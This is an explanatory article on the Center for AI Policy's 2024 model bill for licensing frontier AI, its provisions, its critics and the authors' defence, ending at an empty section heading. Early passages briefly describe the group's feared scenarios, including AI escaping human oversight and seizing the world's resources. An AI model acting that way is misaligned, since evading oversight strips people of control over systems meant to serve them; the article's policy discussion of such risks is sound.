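# The Center for AI Policy's Model Responsible Advanced AI Act and Its Critics

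## The Center for AI Policy and its 2024 model bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (the Act) is a draft federal law under which developers of the most powerful AI systems would have needed permits from a new US agency. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote it and released it on 9 April 2024, offering it as a detailed draft that lawmakers could borrow from. No member of Congress introduced it, so it never had a bill number, a hearing or a vote. Libertarian policy analysts and writers sceptical of AI risk cite the Act as evidence of what people who fear an AI catastrophe would do if they had the power.

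### The group

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and during 2023 hundreds of experts warned publicly that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Policy says it was founded because very few researchers were taking such warnings to policymakers or working out what a law should say. Four volunteers with no political experience started the group in June 2023.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill millions of people or bring down civilisation. According to the document, terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons, or AI could unsettle the international order enough to start an all-out war, or it could escape human oversight and take control of the world's resources. The group considered job losses, bias and invasions of privacy real problems, but outside its expertise.

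When the Center for AI Policy introduced itself on an online forum in August 2023, Thomas Larsen was chief executive, Jason Green-Lowe legislative director and Jakub Kraus chief operating officer. They wanted to build what they called "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. They argued that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, which a government can do only if it has already secured computing resources, understands the risks and is prepared to shut projects down. In their view, the first law to pass should therefore build that capacity, even if it was never used. They said that, unlike groups that were developing ideas and gathering influence for later, CAIP would draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, and would tell officials openly that its motive was the risk of human extinction.

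Larsen (2023) wrote to the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, as CAIP's executive director in October 2023. By the following April, Green-Lowe had the job. He is a lawyer who graduated from Harvard in 2010 and then litigated product safety cases, advised homeless shelters on regulatory compliance and worked as a data scientist. CAIP had hired him to handle legislation, and he kept writing and editing the model bill after he became executive director. Much of the volunteer team left soon after the first professional hires, and CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year.

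Politico's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024) reported that CAIP registered its first lobbyist in late 2023 and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. The disclosures in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* name Kraus as a lobbyist and mention one bill, Senator Brian Schatz's AI Labeling Act of 2023. CAIP's first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It has also acknowledged seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It does not publicly name its individual donors, and it refuses money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware.

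### What a model bill is

A model bill is a full draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt. They can introduce all of it, use one section or ignore it. It has no legal standing. Members of Congress have their own unfinished texts, known as discussion drafts, which FedScoop, a news site on government technology, defined in its coverage of a 2026 House AI proposal as bills not yet formally introduced. A discussion draft gives some indication of what those members might support, whereas a model bill shows only what the outside group wants.

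Groups write model bills partly because legislative staff are short of time, and partly because drafting a law requires decisions that a policy paper can leave open. To turn a recommendation such as "licensing for dangerous systems" into a bill, drafters have to specify which systems it covers, who decides, how fast, and what happens to someone who refuses to apply. Opponents of AI regulation also write model bills. In From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, three critics of a California AI safety bill, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, presented a draft federal law to override state measures like it. They accepted the criticism that their side had published a lot more evidence than policy.

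CAIP invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the Act's text and offered to help adapt portions to each office's needs. This affects the dispute because readers will judge the harshest clauses differently depending on whether they see the Act as a finished demand or a set of options.

### When CAIP published it

The Act is usually dated to its launch in April 2024, but the text is older. In August 2023, CAIP already had "proposed legislation" that included hardware monitoring, licensing, strict liability and emergency powers. The Act's full name appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March 2024 that links to the bill.

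The date was deliberate. On the same morning, the company Gladstone AI released a report on AI risk that the US State Department had commissioned, as Covarrubias (2024) noted in *AI Safety Action Plan*. The executive summary of Gladstone's *AI Action Plan* (2024) sets out five "lines of effort". The first would establish safeguards on advanced AI development, the second and third would build up the government's preparedness and technical capacity, the fourth would put the safeguards into law, and the fifth would extend them internationally. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* describes the fourth as an AI regulatory agency and a legal liability framework, and CAIP announced that its model bill "corresponds to" this line of effort.

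CAIP was matching its own bill to someone else's outline, and it did not claim that Gladstone or the State Department had requested or endorsed the bill. It also said it did not necessarily agree with everything in the 284-page report.

The Center for AI Policy publicly launched the bill four weeks later with a press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. Politico Pro, a subscription policy news service, covered the bill that day and reported that it had no congressional sponsors. Green-Lowe told Politico Pro that CAIP had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the Act and given four briefings for congressional staff.

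### The Act in outline

According to CAIP's release and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *RTFB* (2024), the Act would have created a regulator called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The agency would sort AI systems into tiers of concern. Developers of low-concern systems would have essentially no obligations to it, while developers of high-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for possessing the trained model and for deploying it. The government would track high-performance AI chips and could halt AI work in an emergency. Developers would face civil liability for harm, and people who knowingly broke the central rules could go to prison. Employees who reported violations would have whistleblower protection.

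### Compute, open weights and effective altruism

Much of the argument over these provisions turns on a few technical and political terms.

An AI model of the kind the Act covers is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of the arithmetic this requires, such as a multiplication. The total number of FLOPs in a training run, called its "training compute", is the usual measure of how much computation went into a model.

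The Act's second tier would initially have begun at 10^24 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second without pause would take about 32 years to reach that total, and a thousand such chips would take about twelve days. SB 1047, the California bill that Ball and the others wanted to override, set its threshold a hundred times higher, at more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost of at least $100 million, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The comparison somewhat overstates how much stricter the Act was, because developers who crossed its lower threshold would have had to register and test monthly but would not yet have needed a permit.

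Drafters like compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. But compute is only a stand-in for danger. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a threshold fixed in a statute goes out of date.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it with further training. People in this dispute mostly say "open source", though strictly that term covers more than the weights. Open-weight models are difficult for a licensing law because nobody can take publication back. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor customers, fix a fault or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to copies that other people hold. Mowshowitz, who favours regulation,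 sees a fundamental conflict because open models cannot meet most of the safety requirements he wants, and advocates of open models regard that freedom from control as a virtue.

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Will MacAskill, Toby Ord and two colleagues launched its central organisation in 2012. The movement became publicly known for cheap, measurable help to poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria, but it has also spent heavily on AI safety, which its main funder, Open Philanthropy, made a priority in 2016.

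This history appears in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024), where the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the much stronger accusation that the movement's founders planned from the start to draw people in with global poverty and then steer them towards AI. Her evidence is mostly old forum posts. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", meaning AI risk. Such posts show prominent members giving advice on presentation, but they are weaker evidence that the founders planned to deceive people, particularly as several of the people she quotes were members complaining about the practice.

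Critics of the Act treat it as the work of the effective altruism movement, and CAIP does have ties to the movement. It introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Green-Lowe has described himself as having been an effective altruist for about 15 years. Neither fact shows that anyone else in the movement had approved the text.

### From launch to revision

- **April 2024.** Hostile reactions to the launch appear on social media. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Act "abjectly unconstitutional". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, calls it the most authoritarian technology bill he has read in his career. Matt Mittelsteadt goes after the clause that tells courts what to do if they find part of the law unconstitutional, and Jeremiah Johnson argues that the draft is so inept it will set back the cause of regulation. Mowshowitz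 collects these comments and answers them, taking the bill for a serious first draft that asks too much in places. Some people who share CAIP's fears are uneasy as well, and worry that promoting a bill with no sponsors will backfire.

- **July 2024.** Chilson attacks the Act at greater length in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, calls the article "deeply misleading" and says it is crucial that Congress pass the Act swiftly, which is a good deal more than offering it as a template.

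- **December 2024.** Weiss-Blatt looks back on the year in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) and says CAIP's goal was to "establish a strict licensing regime, clamp down on open-source models" and make developers liable. She does not name the Act. In her article on effective altruism that spring she had used the same words, in quotation marks, for the lobbying of effective altruists in general, so the phrase is poor evidence of how CAIP described its own bill.

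- **April 2025.** The Center for AI Policy (2025) releases a rewritten model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which relies more on private auditors. By then the group is within weeks of running out of money.

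## The critics' case that the Act shows what the safety movement wants

Neil Chilson's first criticism, within a day of the Act's launch in April 2024, was of the bill itself. He called it the most authoritarian technology bill of his career, singled out a passage on Congress and the courts, and wrote that the Act should "SLAM the Overton window shut". (The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can propose without seeming extreme.) By July, in Reason, he was using the Act as evidence about the people who wrote it, the donors who pay for AI safety work, and a separate bill in California.

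Chilson's Reason biography lists him as a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. He now works at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology.

### From manifestos to a draft law

The July article starts with a motive. According to Chilson, effective altruism has turned towards longtermism, which counts the life of a possible future person about as heavily as that of someone alive today. Extinction would then carry an infinite cost, so a longtermist can put an enormous value on making it even slightly less likely. (Longtermists mostly talk about very large costs, not infinite ones, but the argument works nearly as well with a very large number.)

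Chilson accepts that every cause has extremists, citing the climate protesters of Just Stop Oil and the Unabomber, but he finds effective altruism unusual in how prominent its radicals are. He gives three examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential AI safety organisation, wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for the bombing of "rogue" data centres. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster, funded effective altruist organisations. The "AI doomers", as Chilson calls them, also have hundreds of millions of dollars in backing.

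Chilson writes that extremists publish manifestos but "rarely propose legislation exposing just how far they're willing to go", and that CAIP had now done so. It is reasonable to treat a draft law as better evidence of what a movement wants than an essay, because an essayist can demand control over AI without mentioning prison, while someone drafting a bill has to name the offence and the sentence. Much of Chilson's article goes through the measures CAIP chose: permits, emergency seizures, criminal penalties and limits on the courts.

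Chilson then turns to SB 1047, a bill sponsored by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. It had passed the California Senate and was before the lower house. Chilson admits that its language is milder than the Act's but thinks it could have a similar effect. Developers of the most expensive models would have to show in advance that their product could never cause critical damage, which he calls proving a negative to a hostile regulator. He counts more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable" and says a new state regulator, which he expects "AI doomers" to staff, would decide what the word meant. He argues that the drafters hid their authoritarianism in vague wording, and that the mild tone is part of the reason the bill got so far. He concludes that both bills come from one radical faction of effective altruism and should cause alarm.

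Chilson advises reading SB 1047 in light of the Act, which people with the same donors and fears as the state bill's backers wrote when they did not need anyone's vote. A California legislator who saw only the state bill might take it for a modest safety measure.

### How strong the argument is

Chilson mentions only in passing that the Act had no congressional sponsor, but this supports his case. By the time a bill has sponsors and a committee date, its drafters have usually dropped the provisions they could not find votes for. Nobody in Congress had bargained over the Act, so it is a fairly reliable record of what CAIP wanted, or at least of what it was prepared to ask for.

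Chilson could also have quoted Mowshowitz, who had no part in writing the Act and heard of it through a hostile comment from Will Duffield of the Cato Institute. Mowshowitz found eleven core ideas in the bill and strongly agreed with seven, including permits and criminal penalties. He called these "the core of any sane regulatory regime". He had reservations about the rest and thought CAIP set some thresholds too low. But he is a well-known writer on AI risk who read the text closely, and his endorsement of most of its structure is better evidence for Chilson's view of the movement than anything Bankman-Fried did.

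CAIP's answer did little to weaken the argument. In his letter to the magazine, Green-Lowe disputed three of Chilson's claims about particular clauses but did not respond to the points about the movement, its funders or SB 1047.

Chilson's argument is weaker where he moves from one bill to the other. He treats harsh wording in the Act as candour and mild wording in SB 1047 as concealment, so nothing in the Californian text could count against him. He also writes that the state regulator could block a research proposal outright, but SB 1047 had no permit system, and developers would have certified their own compliance. The Act did have a permit system, which seems to have influenced his reading of SB 1047.

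The manifestos also make it harder for Chilson to argue that the bill shows how far the extremists would go, because the bill stops well short of what they had already called for in public. MIRI wants frontier development to stop everywhere, but under the Act, a company that satisfied the agency could have carried on training and selling its models. Chilson might reply that an agency with enough discretion could refuse every application, which would amount to a shutdown.

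Chilson asserts in one sentence that CAIP and CAIS share funders, but names no grant to either group. Politico had already paired the two early in 2024, because both had just begun to lobby Washington directly. It reported that they drew money from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances, and Lightspeed Grants, which Jaan Tallinn backs. The Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against AI regulation, linked CAIS to Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Tallinn is the clearest common donor, since his money also helped to start CAIP. The funding claim is therefore true, but a shared donor does not mean that CAIS had any say in what CAIP wrote.

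### Weiss-Blatt's list

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on technology companies and the press and writes the newsletter AI Panic, reached a similar conclusion. In her Techdirt review of 2024, she wrote that groups worried about extinction had grown into the hundreds with $1.6 billion from the effective altruism movement, and that in 2024 "their policy advocacy became more authoritarian". She then listed six proposals as examples, starting with CAIP's.

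The second is *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a 20-year pause in AI development. Weiss-Blatt contrasts it with the six-month pause that campaigners had asked for in 2023. The third entry is the Future of Life Institute, which wanted strict rules for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The fourth is the International Center for Future Generations, which wanted to prohibit the open release of advanced models at or above the same level. The fifth is Gladstone AI's action plan, which suggested jail for people who release dangerous models. The last is an earlier proposal from CAIS to ban open-source models above 10^23 FLOP, which would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download.

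The list is a useful picture of what such groups were asking for, but it does not show a trend very well. The CAIS limit was the earliest and the strictest, a hundred times lower than the limits proposed in 2024. Elsewhere in the article, Weiss-Blatt reports that Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had suggested a cap of 10^24 in 2023. On this measure the proposals became looser. She has a partial answer in a remark she quotes from the investor Krishnan Rohit, that the danger line is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Models had grown, so a higher limit could cover just as many of them. But that would mean the advocates were about as strict in 2024 as in 2023, and she claimed they had become stricter.

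CAIP's own position had not hardened either. A hiring notice it published in autumn 2023 confirms that it was already making the same main demands. Outsiders could not read the Act's clauses until 2024.

The critics' claims about funding also need qualifying. Weiss-Blatt explains in a note that her $1.6 billion total includes a gift of cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute turned into $665 million, about two-fifths of the total. Another $780 million or so is Open Philanthropy's spending on AI and other catastrophic risks. The US government, not effective altruists, paid for Gladstone's report, under a contract that Weiss-Blatt puts at $250,000.

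### Where the quotation comes from

Weiss-Blatt writes that CAIP "outlined the goal" to license AI strictly, "clamp down on open-source models" and make developers liable under both civil and criminal law. She puts the goal in quotation marks, but the words are probably not CAIP's own, as a reader would assume they were.

CAIP's usual wording is much drier. Its page for the Act listed "permitting, hardware monitoring, civil liability reform", a government office and emergency powers. The closest match to the quotation is an item in its launch release on civil and criminal liability "for non-compliance or misuse of AI systems". Neither text uses "clamp down", a critic's or reporter's phrase that an advocacy group trying to win over Congress would be unlikely to choose.

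Most likely, a journalist wrote the quoted phrase about a wider group of lobbyists and it was later applied to CAIP, but the original source remains unclear. Weiss-Blatt had used the phrase months earlier about effective altruist lobbyists in general. Politico is a plausible source, because it covered CAIP's lobbying early and Weiss-Blatt follows such coverage closely, but it summarised CAIP's demands in other terms: liability for "severe harms", permits for "high-risk" systems, and a power for regulators to pause projects in a clear emergency. That summary does not mention open-source models.

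Weiss-Blatt's quotation is mostly fair as a paraphrase of the Act, which would have created a licensing regime and contained both kinds of liability. The part about open-source models is more contentious. CAIP told the agency to weigh the benefits of open models and not to reject them automatically, but Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought that no open-weight model in the high-concern tier could reasonably pass the tests. The quotation does misrepresent how openly CAIP spoke, because it has the group announcing a crackdown in a critic's language. This matters because the argument that the Act is a confession depends on who chose the words.

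### The same argument before the Act

Brian Chau had drawn a similar conclusion from a different document in 2023. Chau is executive director of the Alliance for the Future, which promised in its founding manifesto to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". He has also written against SB 1047 for Reason, and his newsletter published the draft federal law to override that bill.

In From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, Chau goes through a July 2023 paper on how governments might regulate frontier AI. The paper names three problems for regulators: models gain unexpected abilities, developers struggle to make them safe once people are using them, and copies spread. Chau calls all three synonyms for freedom. In his view, unexpected abilities are innovation and the spread of models is free speech. He thanks effective altruists for "saying the quiet part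 out loud", then parodies the paper with a made-up quotation declaring that totalitarian crackdowns are necessary.

Chau considers the plan less dangerous than the demands of "AI ethics" campaigners because it targets AI and chip companies and would leave ordinary users alone. He also thinks it would work, calling it a "competent crackdown strategy" that only legislators, voters or courts could stop.

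Chau does not seem to have commented on the Act when it appeared. The research page of the Alliance for the Future has items on SB 1047 and on a federal report about AI accountability, but none on CAIP's bill. He had reached his conclusion nine months before CAIP published the bill, and SB 1047 was more urgent because it could become law. For critics like him, the Act was a vivid example of something they already believed. They may have been right, but their agreement with Chilson adds little, since the bill was not what convinced them.

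The critics also rely on one another. The Abundance Institute, where Chilson works, has published *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which cites Weiss-Blatt's 2023 Techdirt review. Reason has published both Chilson and Chau. Such ties are ordinary among people who agree, as are those between CAIP and other safety groups.

### The charge of incompetence

Jeremiah Johnson, a co-founder of the Center for New Liberalism, a pro-market group on the centre-left, called the Act terrible and abjectly incompetent, rather than presenting it as a frightening plan by capable people. He said it would only hurt the cause of regulating AI.

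Mowshowitz suspected that calling the bill a humiliating failure was a tactic, arguing that if enough people hear this about a bill, they will treat it as one. He also asked an acquaintance to read the bill, and withheld his own opinion until he had the answer. The acquaintance, who works on political causes unrelated to AI and has a record of getting things done behind the scenes, found the bill professionally drafted and well thought out, "a very good v1".

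The acquaintance objected mainly to the new agency, arguing that putting the work inside an existing department would have made it easier to hire staff, manage the organisation and enforce the rules from the start. Mowshowitz thought this plausible but was not sure, because a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop a culture suited to the job.

This assessment comes from one anonymous reader, whom a sympathetic blogger chose. The blogger sensibly kept his own view to himself, and the reader's praise is hard to reconcile with abject incompetence. But it answers only half of Johnson's charge, because a well-drafted bill can still harm its cause if it gives opponents an argument to use with undecided legislators. Chilson used the Act this way three months later, when he cited it as a reason to distrust SB 1047. It is unclear whether this changed anyone's vote. Governor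 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, after a broad campaign by academics, start-ups and members of Congress who had many objections to the state bill itself. In her account of the backlash against AI safety, Weiss-Blatt uses the European Union's AI Act and SB 1047 as her two cautionary tales and does not include CAIP's bill.

Johnson's charge is also hard to reconcile with Chilson's. If CAIP's drafters did not know what they were doing, some of the harshest clauses may be mistakes, which would be poor evidence of what anyone wants. Chilson's argument requires the clauses to be deliberate, and Mowshowitz, defending CAIP against Johnson, agrees that they were. The more closely he read, the more he saw "very thoughtful people" who had chosen their provisions with care, and he concluded that opponents disliked the bill because it would do its job.

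### What critics cite now

The Act has largely dropped out of the argument since 2024. CAIP released a revised bill in April 2025 and soon afterwards closed for lack of funding, as it announced in its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. That left no organisation promoting either version. The Act's critics continued to make the same accusation, using other evidence.

In Reason, Chilson next criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which the magazine billed as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress". He had earlier argued that a draft law reveals more than a manifesto, but he was now criticizing a manifesto again, and a much more widely read one.

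Weiss-Blatt's examples changed as well. In December 2025 she wrote about Stop AI, a small San Francisco-area protest group that had once proposed life imprisonment for anyone who broke a cap on training compute. The following spring, Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complained that a new documentary had made alarming people look moderate. To show what they really believed, she cited Yudkowsky's comments on airstrikes, the book and the 20-year pause. The pause had been second on her list for 2024, but the article does not mention CAIP, which had been first.

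Other critics cited no texts and argued only from funding. In November 2025, Fortune reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. By 2026 critics were citing larger sums. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post story on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which put a donor network's spending at $5.9 billion, with $37.8 billion more in pledges. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is at the centre of the network. Weiss-Blatt's total for 2024 was $1.6 billion. The three figures differ too much to measure the same thing.

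Critics also have newer proposals to oppose, and these have politicians behind them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) described a draft under negotiation that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The first two ideas were in the Act. Free-market think tanks have opposed a similar proposal for the government to approve models before release, according to an article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group. They object that the United States has traditionally penalised technology companies after a product does harm, rather than making them ask permission first. There is no evidence that senators took these ideas from CAIP, and AI systems had become far more capable in the meantime. But Chilson had wanted the Act to close the Overton window, and senators were now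 considering some of the same ideas.

The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and in November Reason attacked it, arguing that it would criminalise today's AI. A bill with sponsors in both houses gives a magazine more reason to warn readers of a crackdown than an old draft with none. But the bill is less useful for Chilson's original purpose, because Sanders has spent his career campaigning against billionaires and is hard to present as a tool of a philanthropic movement that they fund.

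## The authors' defence of the Act as a reference text

CAIP wrote a complete bill because it expected Congress to want one some day at short notice. Jason Green-Lowe made this case most fully in May 2025, when the group had about $150,000 left and he was asking people who worry about AI for donations. By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but no member had introduced its bill. Green-Lowe wrote that he did not measure success by whether Congress passed it "this year or next year or at any particular time". Because he was seeking donations, he had a strong incentive to present a bill without sponsors as an asset, but parts of his argument are good.

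### A bill for the next crisis

Green-Lowe argued that Congress does little about a problem until something frightens it, and then passes laws that had seemed impossible. His examples were the Patriot Act, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, after the crash of 2008. He thought AI had already had one such moment in spring 2023, when warnings from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alarmed Congress. But people working on AI safety had no bill to offer and no political network to promote one. Green-Lowe called this a wasted opportunity and said CAIP's mission was to be ready for the next one.

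Free-market campaigners should recognise this strategy from Milton Friedman, who wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas lying around. On this theory, a bill can go years without a sponsor and still be useful when a crisis makes someone want it.

Green-Lowe called the model legislation a "proof of concept" and a "concrete reference point" for discussing improvements and trade-offs. He said nobody else, including Congress, had matched it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023 but never turned it into a bill. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published two pages in April 2024 and a bill that December, but the bill dealt with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction and left out systems that might escape human control. The comparison is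 fair on detail, though a one-page framework from two senators may have more influence in Washington than a full draft from a group that can't vote on legislation.

Green-Lowe used these phrases a year after the launch, but the core of the defence is older. The invitation to use "part or all" of the text was already on the Center for AI Policy's website in March 2024, a month before any critic had attacked it. This suggests that the defence was not just an excuse for a bill that went nowhere.

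An early reader made a similar case in the comments on Mowshowitz's review. This reader argued that CAIP would have been like any other lobby group if it had published a weaker bill with a better chance of passing. By writing a bill that would work in an emergency, the reader said, CAIP showed that only political will was missing.

The plan depended on CAIP still operating. Green-Lowe said that a movement needs political connections as well as a finished proposal before the critical moment comes, and CAIP lost most of its connections when its money ran out. CAIP keeps the text on its website, and Green-Lowe still offers free, confidential comments on other people's draft bills. But when senators began working in 2026 on a law to block unsafe models, CAIP no longer had a lobbying team.

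### What drafting made CAIP decide

Green-Lowe also argued that writing a bill improves the policy, because a drafter who has to name the responsible office may find that the office is unwilling to take on the role.

Congressional staff kept asking CAIP which cabinet department should run its proposed regulatory office, so the group studied the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. One candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within Commerce that publishes voluntary guidance on AI but does not regulate anyone. NIST employees told CAIP that they had no interest in enforcing AI safety rules. Green-Lowe remarked that a literature review would not have revealed this, because academics seldom write about what NIST wants. CAIP eventually concluded that Commerce would have to create a new regulatory office.

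Romney's bill contained the same solution. It would have set up an AI safety review office inside the Commerce Department, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. In that statement, Green-Lowe praised the bill as the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight of frontier AI systems". There is no sign that Romney's staff took the idea from CAIP, but the fact that both arrived at it is some evidence in its favour.

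The example also corrects the Act. Mowshowitz understood the 2024 text to create a new agency outside any existing one, and the person with political experience he consulted thought this was its biggest mistake. The example therefore supports Green-Lowe's point about drafting, though CAIP learned part of the lesson by showing people a draft that got the answer wrong.

Drafting left other questions unanswered. Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder, was keen to make frontier developers carry a minimum amount of insurance, but the group never settled what the minimum should be, how large a deductible to allow, or who would pay if a disaster bankrupted the insurer. The Act simply allowed the agency to require insurance.

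The drafters left much else for the agency to decide. They listed the factors it should consider when scoring a permit application but did not set the score needed for a permit. They provided for application fees without setting the amounts. For "extremely high-concern" systems, the most dangerous tier, the agency would have had a year to write a definition and thirty months to write the rules for deployment. Mowshowitz complained that CAIP had avoided much of the argument about costs by passing it to the new agency. A congressional office that borrowed the text would have got a detailed procedure for making decisions, but many of the hardest decisions would have remained unmade.

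### The letter to Reason

Green-Lowe described the bill quite differently in July 2024, when he replied to Chilson in Reason. He wrote that it was "crucial that Congress swiftly passes" the Act, so that rules would be in place before AI systems became "too powerful to control". He spent most of the letter disputing Chilson's account of the bill's scope, its treatment of open-source projects and the length of its emergency powers. He did not argue that Chilson had mistaken a template for a demand, which would have been the natural reply if he had thought of the Act mainly as a template.

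This is hard to reconcile with his statement ten months later that CAIP did not think in terms of passing the bill at any particular time. The letter's form explains some of the difference. People who write to magazines about a bill they support usually end by asking for its passage, and a three-paragraph letter leaves little room to explain how model legislation works. CAIP also did not act as if it expected a vote. Sixteen days after the letter, it acknowledged in another publication that the election-year calendar made major legislation difficult. CAIP had also mixed the two messages in its launch release, where it quoted Green-Lowe as saying that federal legislation "must be passed" and, a paragraph later, telling interested parties "Our door is open".

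A bill can serve as a reference text even if its authors also want it passed. A union that opens pay talks by asking for ten per cent wants ten per cent but will probably settle for less. The Center for AI Policy wanted the whole Act passed but was willing to accept parts of it. In 2025 it said it would gladly help an office write a compromise bill or split off a small portion, and it was flexible about whether its name appeared.

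This defence explains why CAIP published a full bill that had no sponsor, but it does not excuse anything in the bill. Once Green-Lowe had asked Congress to pass the text, Chilson was entitled to treat every clause as something CAIP wanted to make law. To his credit, Green-Lowe did not dismiss any clause as just an illustration. He argued that the clauses Chilson had attacked were reasonable or that Chilson had misread them.

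CAIP called the 2025 revision "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance of survival. The second description suggests that CAIP did not see the bill as aspirational, and it does not seem to have used that word for either version. An outsider might use it because the bill asks for more than Congress is likely to give.

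Green-Lowe told donors that CAIP's proposals were as strong as the group could make them while still getting Congress to listen. Congressional aides gave his staff blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research (work towards AI far more capable than people), but invited them back when they raised mandatory security audits. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if anyone could enact and enforce it. CAIP was not campaigning for one, though it wanted the government to be able to impose a pause.

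This complicates Chilson's claim that the Act exposed how far its authors were willing to go. By 2025, at least, CAIP was proposing less than its director thought best, because Congress would not have listened to more. Chilson could fairly answer that this makes things worse, since he had hoped the Act would close the Overton window and Green-Lowe was telling donors that CAIP meant to move it.

Chilson could also have pointed out that Green-Lowe described the Act differently to different audiences. He called it a "commonsense" framework in his letter to Reason, but told donors that CAIP was free to push for "more radical proposals, like the ones in our model legislation". With donors he was comparing the bill with very modest measures, such as more money for NIST, and he may have meant both descriptions. Still, someone who read only the letter would not have guessed that he considered the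 bill radical by any standard.

### The smaller plans

CAIP did offer Congress less than the full bill, which is better evidence for the template defence than anything Green-Lowe said about it. Sixteen days after his letter, the Center for AI Policy published *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which contained three short proposals meant to attract a consensus. Congress would strengthen cybersecurity standards for AI, require preparations for AI emergencies, and improve protection for whistleblowers, possibly with payments for people who reported risks. The plan shared whistleblower protection with the Act but did not include permits.

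The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after President Trump's second inauguration, kept the same three themes and was more specific:

- **Whistleblowers.** Federal law protects people who report wrongdoing in meat processing, aviation and finance, but has no equivalent for employees of AI companies. CAIP wanted to cover employees who reported that their company had broken the law, failed to keep a public safety commitment, or built a model that might cause critical harm.
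- **Cybersecurity.** AI companies would have to report security breaches to the government, and new programmes would bring them together with security researchers.
- **Safety planning.** The government would plan for AI disasters as it does for natural ones. Companies training the most powerful models would have to do some minimum safety planning and share the results with the government, ideally with outsiders checking that they followed their plans.

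Only the last of these put much of a duty on developers, and CAIP noted that many of them had already promised to do something similar voluntarily.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote in *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*, a web page listing its work, that support for the "major policy changes" in the model bill would take time, and that offices wanting to act that year could begin with these "shovel-ready" plans. A suspicious reader might conclude that CAIP saw whistleblower protection as a first step towards a licensing regime. CAIP probably did hope for that, but a member of Congress could have voted for whistleblower protection and rejected the rest.

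CAIP also advised congressional offices on their own bills. Green-Lowe said that three offices had accepted its edits, for example to give a safety office more power or to keep safety officials financially independent. He would not name the offices, because that would break Washington's conventions, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the bills passed. The Act's stated purpose was to provide text for others to borrow, but Green-Lowe did not claim that any office had copied a section of it, and no one is known to have done so.

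### The 2025 revision

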